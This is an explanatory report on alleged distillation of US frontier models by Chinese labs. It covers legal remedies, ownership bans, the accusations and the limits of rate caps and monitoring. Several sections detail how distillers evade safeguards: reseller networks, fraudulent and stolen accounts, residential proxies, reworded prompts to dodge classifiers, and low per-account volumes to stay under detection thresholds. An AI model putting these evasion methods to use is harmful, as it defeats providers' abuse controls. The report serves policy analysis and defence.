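Contract terms may matter more in Europe. The preamble to the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to reverse engineer a product they acquired lawfully, unless a contract restricts this. A European court could therefore hold that an anti-distillation clause prevents a rival developer from using reverse engineering as a defence. The provider would still need to show that it has a trade secret, and *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, an article on the European position, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat answers available to thousands of users as confidential.

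### False identities and blocked users

A provider has a stronger case when it objects to how the lab gained access than when it objects to how the lab used the answers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Companies can sue under it if they have at least $5,000 in qualifying losses, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion.

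Some courts once let companies use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence plate database, against his department's rules. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on Claude's answers may break a contract but doesn't violate the Act.

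In 2022 the Ninth Circuit also sided with hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought the hacking law probably didn't apply to pages that anyone could open. An API is different because it requires an account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook accounts after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. The company had also switched IP addresses to get around a block. Although the account holders had given their permission, the court held that the company no longer had authorization after the letter.

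A banned lab that returns under invented names looks much like Power Ventures. *License to Distill*, from the venture capital firm Variant, similarly counts users as unauthorized when a provider has explicitly banned them or revoked their access. A provider that wants to keep this claim available should therefore send the lab a letter that names it, rather than rely on a general rule in its terms.

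The lab could answer that the provider approved each new account and accepted payment. If the provider had never banned it by name, the lab could add that only the terms excluded it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can appear in a contract. A lab that hides its location to get past a block is in a worse position than one that only ignored a clause in the terms.

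The provider could also sue for fraud. It would have to show that the lab or its agent lied about who it was, that the provider relied on the lie when it opened the account, and that the provider suffered harm. Copyright law is less likely to preempt this claim because copyright infringement doesn't involve a lie. California courts can also award punitive damages for fraud. Anthropic's cap on damages might not apply, because state law doesn't let people use a contract to escape liability for their own fraud.

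Fraud and hacking claims make it easier to establish that the lab did something wrong, but they don't solve the problem of proving loss. A hacking claim can cover the cost of finding and closing the accounts, but this may be tiny compared with what the answers were worth to the lab. No court has said that a provider can recover the value of a student model because someone obtained the model's training data through a false account.

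Access claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act look weaker. The Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, but Henderson and Lemley point out that a model's outputs probably aren't copyrighted works. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's guardrails isn't circumvention under the Act.

A provider could also sue for trespass to its servers. In California, it would have to show that the traffic damaged or impaired them. A judge allowed X's amended complaint against Bright Data, which alleged server failures, to proceed. Paid requests spread over thousands of accounts are unlikely to cause such failures.

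### Whether the ban on competing is itself illegal

A lab that gets sued may argue that the provider is violating antitrust law by denying it access. But US antitrust law generally lets companies choose their customers. In 2020, a federal judge rejected hiQ's antitrust claims that LinkedIn had to give it access to data. Anthropic probably ran little antitrust risk when it cut off OpenAI and xAI.

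A developer takes more legal risk by attaching conditions to API access than by refusing it. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge let customers proceed with a claim that LinkedIn gave better API access to firms that promised not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley note that courts often strike down agreements between direct competitors not to compete, and that California voids most such promises as a matter of policy.

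OpenAI's clause restricts only the use of outputs, so it is narrower than a promise to stay out of the market. Anthropic's wider ban is more open to challenge. Anyone challenging either clause under antitrust law would normally have to show that the provider has enough market power to harm competition. That is hard to do while several American companies sell comparable models and Chinese labs give theirs away.

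Providers face more legal risk when they act together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Warning each other about fake accounts is probably defensible. An agreement not to sell to a particular company would be riskier, because courts treat a boycott by competitors more harshly than a single company's refusal to sell.

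### Suing a Chinese lab

Suppose a provider in San Francisco bans a Chinese lab by letter, then finds that resellers have opened 25,000 accounts under false names and that these accounts have sent it 29 million requests. The provider sues the lab in federal court in California for breach of contract, fraud and unauthorized access. The numbers match Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, but the rest of the example is hypothetical.

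The lab would first argue that the court has no jurisdiction over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. The provider's terms may name California as the place for lawsuits, but the lab would insist that only the resellers accepted those terms. The provider could answer that the lab deliberately targeted a Californian company. For the hacking claim, the provider may also be able to rely on the lab's dealings with the United States as a whole.

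Next the provider has to serve the lab, which means delivering the court papers to it. China belongs to an international convention under which foreign plaintiffs send documents through its Ministry of Justice, and it objects to delivery by post. Going through the ministry can take many months, sometimes more than a year. Some American judges have allowed plaintiffs to serve Chinese defendants by email, while others think the convention forbids it. If the lab has an American subsidiary, the provider may be able to serve the papers there.

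The provider has records of payment details, internet addresses and the text of requests, which may show that the accounts were coordinated. Timing could be some of the best evidence. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. A court in a civil case only has to find that the provider's account is more likely than not to be true, so a pattern like this could help the provider considerably.

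To prove that the lab trained on the answers, the provider would want the lab's training data. If that data is stored in China, Chinese law forbids the lab to give it to a foreign court without government approval. An American judge can order the lab to produce it anyway and, if the lab refuses, can tell the jury to assume that the data would have hurt the lab's case. The lab could in turn demand to know how the provider detects distillation, which the provider would much rather keep secret, and where the provider got its own training data.

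The lab may also argue that distillation is common practice. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the accusation against Alibaba by calling distillation a widely adopted technique. This argument is a weak answer to a claim about false names, but it could make a judge reluctant to treat the student model as stolen property.

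The lab might not appear in court. The court could then enter a default judgment, accepting the provider's factual claims because nobody disputed them. The provider would still have to prove the amount of its loss. If each exchange cost 3 cents, another invented figure, the lab would have paid about $870,000, or $35 per account. Under a cap like Anthropic's, $870,000 would be the most the provider could recover for breach of contract, and its legal fees could easily be higher. The provider might recover more for fraud if the court accepted an estimate of what the answers were worth.

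Collecting damages depends on where the lab keeps its assets. Alibaba does business in the United States and has property there that a court could seize. A lab with no American office may have no assets in the country, and the provider would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest, and a case about access to American AI would invite all three objections. They can also refuse if the plaintiff didn't serve the defendant properly, so a provider that served the lab by email to save a year might be unable to collect.

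All of this could take two years or more, and the lab may have replaced the student model several times by then. A lawsuit therefore can't do much to delay a follower unless the threat of being sued discourages distillation in the first place. That threat is more serious for a company like Alibaba than for a small lab with no foreign business.

The provider might get more from suing the resellers. It can sue unnamed defendants and ask the court for permission to demand records from American banks, cloud companies and payment services. Those records could identify the people who run the accounts, some of whom may live in countries where an American judgment is easier to enforce.

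## Bans on Chinese-controlled customers and how they are evaded

Because lawsuits against Chinese labs are slow and uncertain, American providers try not to sell to them. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in 2024, and Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are located, in 2025. Anthropic says Chinese labs have since obtained tens of millions of answers through intermediaries, and three US government agencies have made similar accusations.

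### From location to ownership

Before 2024, OpenAI's services were officially unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong, but developers there could reach the API through proxies and servers abroad, according to Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking their traffic on July 9. It gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) posted notices inviting OpenAI's customers to switch to their models. US agencies later accused both companies of distillation, so the block may have sent customers to the followers that providers want to hold back.

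Providers that block customers by location rely on clues such as the IP address a request comes from. A lab in Beijing can get around this by sending its requests through a server in Singapore. A Chinese company with a real office in Singapore doesn't need to hide its location, because its requests come from a country where the provider does business.

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, from using Claude if their ownership puts them under the control of a region where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China. The ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

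Majority ownership is therefore enough for a ban, but it may not be necessary. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company only 36% of the London firm, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. It therefore controls the firm, and the general rule should apply. A developer with a 45% Chinese shareholder is a harder case, and Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it would judge one.

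The rule took effect immediately and could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's sales were then running at more than $5 billion a year, so the loss would be a few percent of its revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the rule the first such limit by an American AI company.

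Distillation was a secondary reason for Anthropic's ban. The company wrote that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications for the military. It added that they might use its models to advance their own, through techniques such as distillation. The ban could therefore serve some of its purposes even if it did little to slow rival developers.

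### Checking who the customer is

An API request doesn't reveal who owns the company that sent it. A provider can ask for the company's name and look it up in a public register, but many registers don't list the shareholders of private companies. A lab that expects a refusal can also have someone else open the account.

Requiring identity documents solves part of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organizations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organization has to show a government ID from a country OpenAI supports, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. If every account needed this check, a network of 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 people with valid documents. But an ID shows only that a real person opened the account, and a reseller can pay people to do that.

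Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because these were the most common routes for fraudulent accounts. Fraudsters may favor these routes because students and new companies often have little history to check, and such programs tend to offer free or cheap access. Stricter checks also turn away some honest students and founders who can't produce the required documents.

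A provider has less control when another company sells its models. When OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Anthropic's ownership rule also covers customers who buy Claude through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. But the cloud company signs up the customer and takes the payment, so Anthropic depends on it for information about the customer.

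Other vendors combine models from many developers in a single service. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that Chinese labs use such vendors because the vendors automatically hide user information. They also accused the labs of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

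These gaps are hard to close because the lab can choose among the routes. If Anthropic and two cloud companies check every customer carefully but a third cloud company doesn't, the lab can move its requests there.

### Resellers and their ordinary customers

Most of the alleged evasion involves resellers, known in China as "transfer stations". A reseller holds accounts with American providers, passes its customers' requests to the models and returns the answers. The provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the customers behind them. Anthropic calls the largest reseller networks "hydra clusters", because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. The company said that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

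Many of those customers are not involved in distillation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers through the code that academics publish with their papers. Among 2,113 papers from two conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which sent requests to an unofficial reseller. They then searched for the resellers' addresses elsewhere and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them, many by researchers in China and other places where providers restrict access.

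These researchers didn't always get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of reseller and model across three of the resellers. They identified each model by its answers to a fixed set of questions, a method that was right 96% of the time on known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this check. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers most like those of a small open model from Zhipu. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

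A lab that trained on such answers could end up paying for GPT-5 and distilling a much weaker model. But a large lab can detect the substitution more easily than a graduate student can. It can regularly send questions whose answers it knows and drop any reseller that fails. The three US agencies say Chinese labs already have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they receive. The study also didn't test Claude, and a lab that buys millions of answers may get better service than an academic.

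Even honest customers' requests can become training data. A reseller that handles a programmer's conversation with Claude can keep a copy and sell it to a lab. The lab then gets a real problem and Claude's solution without sending any requests itself. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct distillation. A reseller's traffic is difficult to divide into ordinary use and distillation because the same exchange can be both.

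### The accusations

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, information attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic said it had traced them to specific researchers at the lab. It linked accounts to Moonshot through details that matched the public profiles of the lab's senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product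 plans.

The content of some requests also suggested that they were meant for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. An ordinary business would be unlikely to need this in bulk.

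Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab ran the 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Constantin reported that Anthropic had also told White House officials, and that the operators targeted Claude's skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps). As described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), the letter contained no explanation, comparable to the one in Anthropic's February post, of how the company had identified Alibaba.

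On September 10 Anthropic published a wider report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that accused seven Chinese labs, with Zhipu, the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime named for the first time. Anthropic also attributed to Moonshot another 23 million exchanges made between May and July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

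CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. If this is true, people who thought they were using a Chinese model sent their data to an American company. One request contained working login details tied to a Russian defence agency. Passing on a request becomes distillation only if the lab saves Claude's answer and trains on it. The practice also gives the lab realistic requests that a provider can't easily tell from normal use.

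The other American providers have revealed less. OpenAI told a House committee in a February 2026 memo that people at DeepSeek had developed ways around its restrictions, including intermediaries that hide where requests come from. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Google said private companies and researchers around the world were trying to copy its models, but it didn't name any lab.

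The three US agencies made the strongest accusations in their September advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, though SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they presented no direct evidence of this.

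### How much the counts prove

All the precise counts come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check them against its records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It used the accusations in its February post to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and it sent the June letter just before a Senate hearing on AI. Lichtenberg (2026) found in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the public reaction was notably sceptical, partly because of Anthropic's own record of training on other people's work. This doesn't mean the counts are false, and Anthropic would risk a good deal by inventing them in a letter to senators.

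Other organizations have repeated the counts, which can make them look better confirmed than they are. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, based on Anthropic's February and June disclosures. The figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million exchanges, because Anthropic had rounded its February total down to 16 million. SCSP's total also leaves out the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot. SCSP calls the numbers allegations by a provider and warns that the use of a reseller doesn't prove distillation.

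Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts gives some idea of how the traffic looked to Anthropic.

| Activity alleged by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-linked operators, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Alibaba-linked operators, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Moonshot passing on requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

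An account that sends six or even 26 requests a day looks like an ordinary user. The true rates were probably higher, because Anthropic was banning accounts and few would have lasted the full period. Even so, rates this low explain why Anthropic looks for links between accounts instead of judging each one separately. On the busiest day, the operators either cared less about hiding or had fewer accounts left.

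The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much training data a lab got, because a coding assistant may send dozens of requests to fix one bug as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. If each task took 50 exchanges, a figure chosen only for illustration, 28.8 million exchanges would amount to 576,000 tasks.

Some of the exchanges may also have come from staff who were using Claude to do their jobs. If each engineer's coding assistant sent 500 requests a day for 30 working days, fewer than 2,000 engineers would produce 28.8 million exchanges, and Alibaba has many more than that. Such use would still violate Anthropic's ban, but it wouldn't be distillation. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development.

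Anthropic said in its February post that so many near-identical prompts didn't look like normal use. The prompts are a good reason to think much of the traffic was for training, but Anthropic hasn't said what share. It also hasn't said whether its totals exclude requests from unrelated customers. This could matter a great deal if the 24,000 accounts in its February count include the network of more than 20,000.

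The agencies' advisory adds some support, since the agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks and they describe distillation of four companies' models. But they don't publish their evidence. They also repeat some of Anthropic's findings, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so the advisory is not a fully independent check.

### The dates in the advisory

The agencies also give a timeline that conflicts with the models' release dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after that, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the original R1 can't have been trained on their outputs.

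However, DeepSeek released several updates under the same names, and those updates could explain most of the list. The table shows which of the twelve models came out before each DeepSeek release. "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" are the agencies' names and don't exactly match any OpenAI product, so their places in the table are guesses.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Models on the agencies' list that had come out since the previous row |
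|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, possibly "GPT-4 Mini" |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3 update | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4, probably "GPT-4 Nano" |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

If "R1 and V3" means every version up to V3.2, then DeepSeek could have used all twelve. GPT-5 came out only two weeks before V3.1, so it too was more likely used to train V3.2. The agencies also seem to use names loosely elsewhere. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released an update, M2.1, in December.

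Later versions of R1 don't fully explain the agencies' account, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after "mid-2025", when they say the distillation ended. Either DeepSeek continued for longer than they say, or they merged lists of models from different periods. This doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it weakens the advisory as evidence about the original R1. Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one smaller model were available in time to be used for it.

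The agencies' list for Moonshot has other oddities. Its 18 entries include one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". They also include GPT-OSS 20B, an open model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers and distilled without evading any ban.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek did disclose in its V3 technical report that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, so people who quoted it as the full cost of the model were wrong.

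### Replies from China

The Chinese government denies the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander" in April 2026, according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress in AI came from its own technological strength. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

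After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the officials had no evidence or legal basis for the accusation. It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and accused Washington of a double standard. It also cited how soon Chinese models appear after American ones as a sign that they aren't copies. The reply is translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

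A lab needs time to collect answers, filter them and train on them, so a model that appears a few weeks after its supposed teacher probably learned little from it. But the lab could have spent months beforehand training on answers from the teacher's predecessors, and it could have added the newer model's answers late in training, during fine-tuning.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair, since distillation is common in the United States too. But DeepSeek lets anyone distill R1, so an American developer can do it without using a false name, whereas Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies.

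The Associated Press (2026) reported that in September the ministry again called distillation common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes the American motive as keeping access to advanced AI in line with American interests. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that neither the Foreign Ministry nor the companies had publicly addressed what the agencies said about each company. Nobody has therefore offered another explanation for the traffic that Anthropic describes, though the companies' silence isn't an admission, since a lab has little to gain from discussing its training data in public.

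### What the bans achieve

If Anthropic's counts are roughly right, its bans have not kept the largest Chinese labs away from Claude. Anthropic announced tighter checks in February 2026, and the alleged Alibaba campaign began two months later. The share of access that the restrictions stop (*s* in the formula for months withheld) therefore looks low for these labs. It may not be zero, because nobody knows how much access they would have bought if Anthropic had let them open accounts in their own names.

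The bans probably work better against companies that have a reputation and foreign customers to protect. A Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore, for example, may stop using Claude. That serves Anthropic's aim of keeping its technology out of companies under Chinese control, but it does nothing to slow a rival lab.

Evading the bans may lower the price of answers. According to SecureWorld's account of the advisory, transfer stations charge a fraction of the official price. Many people sharing a subscription with a fixed monthly fee can pay less than they would per token, and a reseller can also save money by supplying a weaker model than it advertises.

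The extra burden of using resellers is engineering time and lost secrecy. A lab's engineers have to find resellers, check that the answers come from the model the lab paid for, and replace accounts that providers ban. The reseller also sees the lab's requests, which reveal what it is working on, and could sell them to a competitor. This burden is modest for a company with thousands of engineers but would be heavier for a small lab.

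Supply is also less reliable. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, four had closed by the time the paper was finished, and the team couldn't identify the operators of 15. A customer whose reseller disappears may have no one to ask for a refund. An interruption of a few days hardly matters to a lab collecting a fixed set of answers, but it is more serious for one that relies on Claude for live grading.

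Finally, the ban makes a violation easier to prove, because Anthropic needs to show only who controlled the account. Without the ban, a Chinese lab could openly buy answers and claim that it was only comparing models or writing software for its own use. Anthropic would then have to show that the lab had used the answers to build a competitor.

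## Rate limits and usage monitoring

Ownership checks fail when a lab hides behind a reseller. Rate limits and monitoring can still work because they depend on an account's behavior rather than its owner.

### What a rate limit caps

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each model, and a cap on spending per calendar month. All of them apply to the whole organization, so a company's engineers share one allowance. On Start, the lowest standard tier, an organization can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute, receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute and spend up to $500 a month. On Scale, the highest, the limits are 13,000 requests and 2 million output tokens a minute, and $200,000 a month. Larger customers negotiate their own limits.

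Input text that a customer has stored for reuse doesn't count toward the input limit. A distiller who starts every request with the same long instructions can therefore store them and send more requests within that limit.

Limits rise with an account's standing. Anthropic may start a new customer on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which increase automatically as the customer builds a history of use. OpenAI's *Rate limits* bases limits on how much credit a customer has bought. A customer who has bought $5 of credit can send the strongest models 5,000 requests a minute, while one who has bought $500 can send 15,000 and spend up to $200,000 a month. A distiller easily meets these thresholds, since it wants to buy a lot of answers anyway. It may not need to build up an account at all, because Anthropic says resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, which come with the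 victims' limits and good records.

Providers built rate limits mainly to manage load. OpenAI says it uses them to stop people from flooding the API, share access fairly, and keep total traffic manageable. It also limits how fast a customer's traffic may grow, advising customers above 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This protects servers from sudden surges but does not stop someone from collecting answers at a steady pace for six weeks. Anthropic, however, says its low starting limits also help prevent fraud and abuse.

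### Spreading requests over many accounts

The standard limits are far too high to stop distillation by themselves. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, a single Start account limited to 400,000 output tokens a minute could collect 576,000 answers a day, or 28.8 million in 50 days. Anthropic attributed the same number of exchanges to the Alibaba-linked operators over 45 days in spring 2026.

The spending cap would stop this account much sooner. At 3 cents per exchange, the same invented price as before, the account would reach its $500 limit in about 42 minutes. But all 28.8 million exchanges would cost $864,000, and five accounts on the Scale tier could together spend that in a month.

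The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, according to The Standard, so each handled an average of about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. At 3 cents per exchange, each account's usage would cost about $23 a month, far below any cap. The operators could have stayed within the limits with far fewer accounts, so they probably wanted each one to look normal, expected to lose many of them, or both.

Anthropic's later figures show the same pattern, with one exception. In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July but didn't give the number of accounts. If Alibaba still used 25,000 accounts, each sent an average of about 66 requests a day. Xiaomi sent some 400,000 requests through 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 a day per account. Zhipu was less cautious. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one Zhipu pipeline over ten days in June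 and linked the operation to 273 accounts, or about 280 exchanges a day per account.

A cap would have to be close to 26 requests per account per day to slow the Alibaba-linked operators. They collected about 640,000 exchanges a day, so the number of accounts they would need depends on the cap. The last column of the table uses the same invented figures as before for a coding assistant, 50 requests per task and 500 a day.

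| Daily cap per organization | Accounts needed for 640,000 exchanges a day | What an honest organization could do in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 640 | Supply two engineers |
| 100 requests | 6,400 | Finish two coding tasks |
| 26 requests | about 25,000 | Finish half a coding task |
| 10 requests | 64,000 | Finish a fifth of a coding task |

A cap of ten requests a day per account would make the API useless to almost every business, but the operators could get around it by opening 39,000 more accounts. If each new account cost them $1, also an invented figure, this would add less than 5% to the cost of the answers.

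Low caps make more sense for accounts that are new or already under suspicion. Anthropic's Evaluation tier covers some new accounts. Anthropic also sets stricter limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Such limits work best together with quick bans. The number of answers a distiller gets from an account is its daily rate times the number of days it stays open. At 26 requests a day, an account needs about 45 days to collect 1,150 answers. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack. To collect 1,150 answers in that time, an account would have to send almost ten requests a minute. A low starting limit could prevent that with little harm to customers who are only trying out the service.

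### What monitoring looks for

Developers can monitor single requests, the history of one account, or the connections between accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had built tools for all three, though it gave few details. Some of its classifiers are designed to detect requests meant to draw out Claude's reasoning, such as those asking it to describe the thinking behind an answer it has already given.

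Most requests reveal little about whether they are meant for distillation. In Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with real data and complete reasoning. A consultant might write the same thing. Besides repetition, Anthropic looks for prompts that concentrate on a few skills and request material that would be especially useful in training.

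Repeated wording can reveal a distillation campaign. Anthropic says Alibaba's pipeline added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags. A provider that knows the prompt can search for it and find every account that uses it. The distiller can respond by having a model reword the prompt each time. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed real conversations between its own models and their users. Its requests would have been harder to spot because neither the wording nor the 13 requests a day would have looked unusual.

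A provider then has to look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, which Anthropic took as a sign that software was distributing the work among them. According to SecureWorld, the three US agencies also tell providers in their September advisory to look for similar registration details, frequent switching between models, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and subscriptions that get far more use than their price would suggest.

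Distillers can pay to avoid many of these links. Anthropic says Alibaba used a group of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Having that group ready suggests that Alibaba treated replacing banned accounts as a normal business expense.

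Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that traces links between accounts may therefore find a reseller but not the lab behind a given request. This hardly matters for blocking distillation, and one ban can interrupt several labs. It matters more if the provider wants to accuse one of them in public or in court.

### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

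Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when distillation is rare. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which one in 1,000 is for distillation. A classifier that catches 90% of the distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 90,000 requests correctly and 99,900 wrongly.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| For distillation | 100,000 | 90,000 |
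| Everything else | 99,900,000 | 99,900 |

More than half of the flagged requests are innocent, even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9% of ordinary requests. An error rate near 0.1% is realistic, since 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for reasoning extraction has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Whether the errors are tolerable depends on how the provider responds to a flag. A customer can tolerate one blocked answer but may lose their business if the provider closes the account.

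Combining the evidence from each account's requests can make detection much more accurate. Suppose the 100 million requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and 1,000 of these accounts are used only for distillation. Each distilling account then sets off about 90 alarms, while an honest one sets off 0.1 on average. If the provider acts once an account reaches three alarms, it catches nearly every distiller and wrongly accuses about 150 honest customers. If it waits for five alarms, it can expect to accuse no honest customers.

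This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on honest customers at random, which is too optimistic. A company that writes mathematics exercises may ask for step-by-step solutions all day and set off the classifier every time. In the worst case, all 99,900 false alarms come from 999 customers whose every request looks like distillation. The provider would then flag 1,000 distillers and 999 honest customers, so combining the evidence would have helped very little. SecureWorld warns that large business customers and people who run benchmarks may be mistaken for distillers in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce such mistakes by letting these customers explain their work in advance, though a distiller could also invent an explanation.

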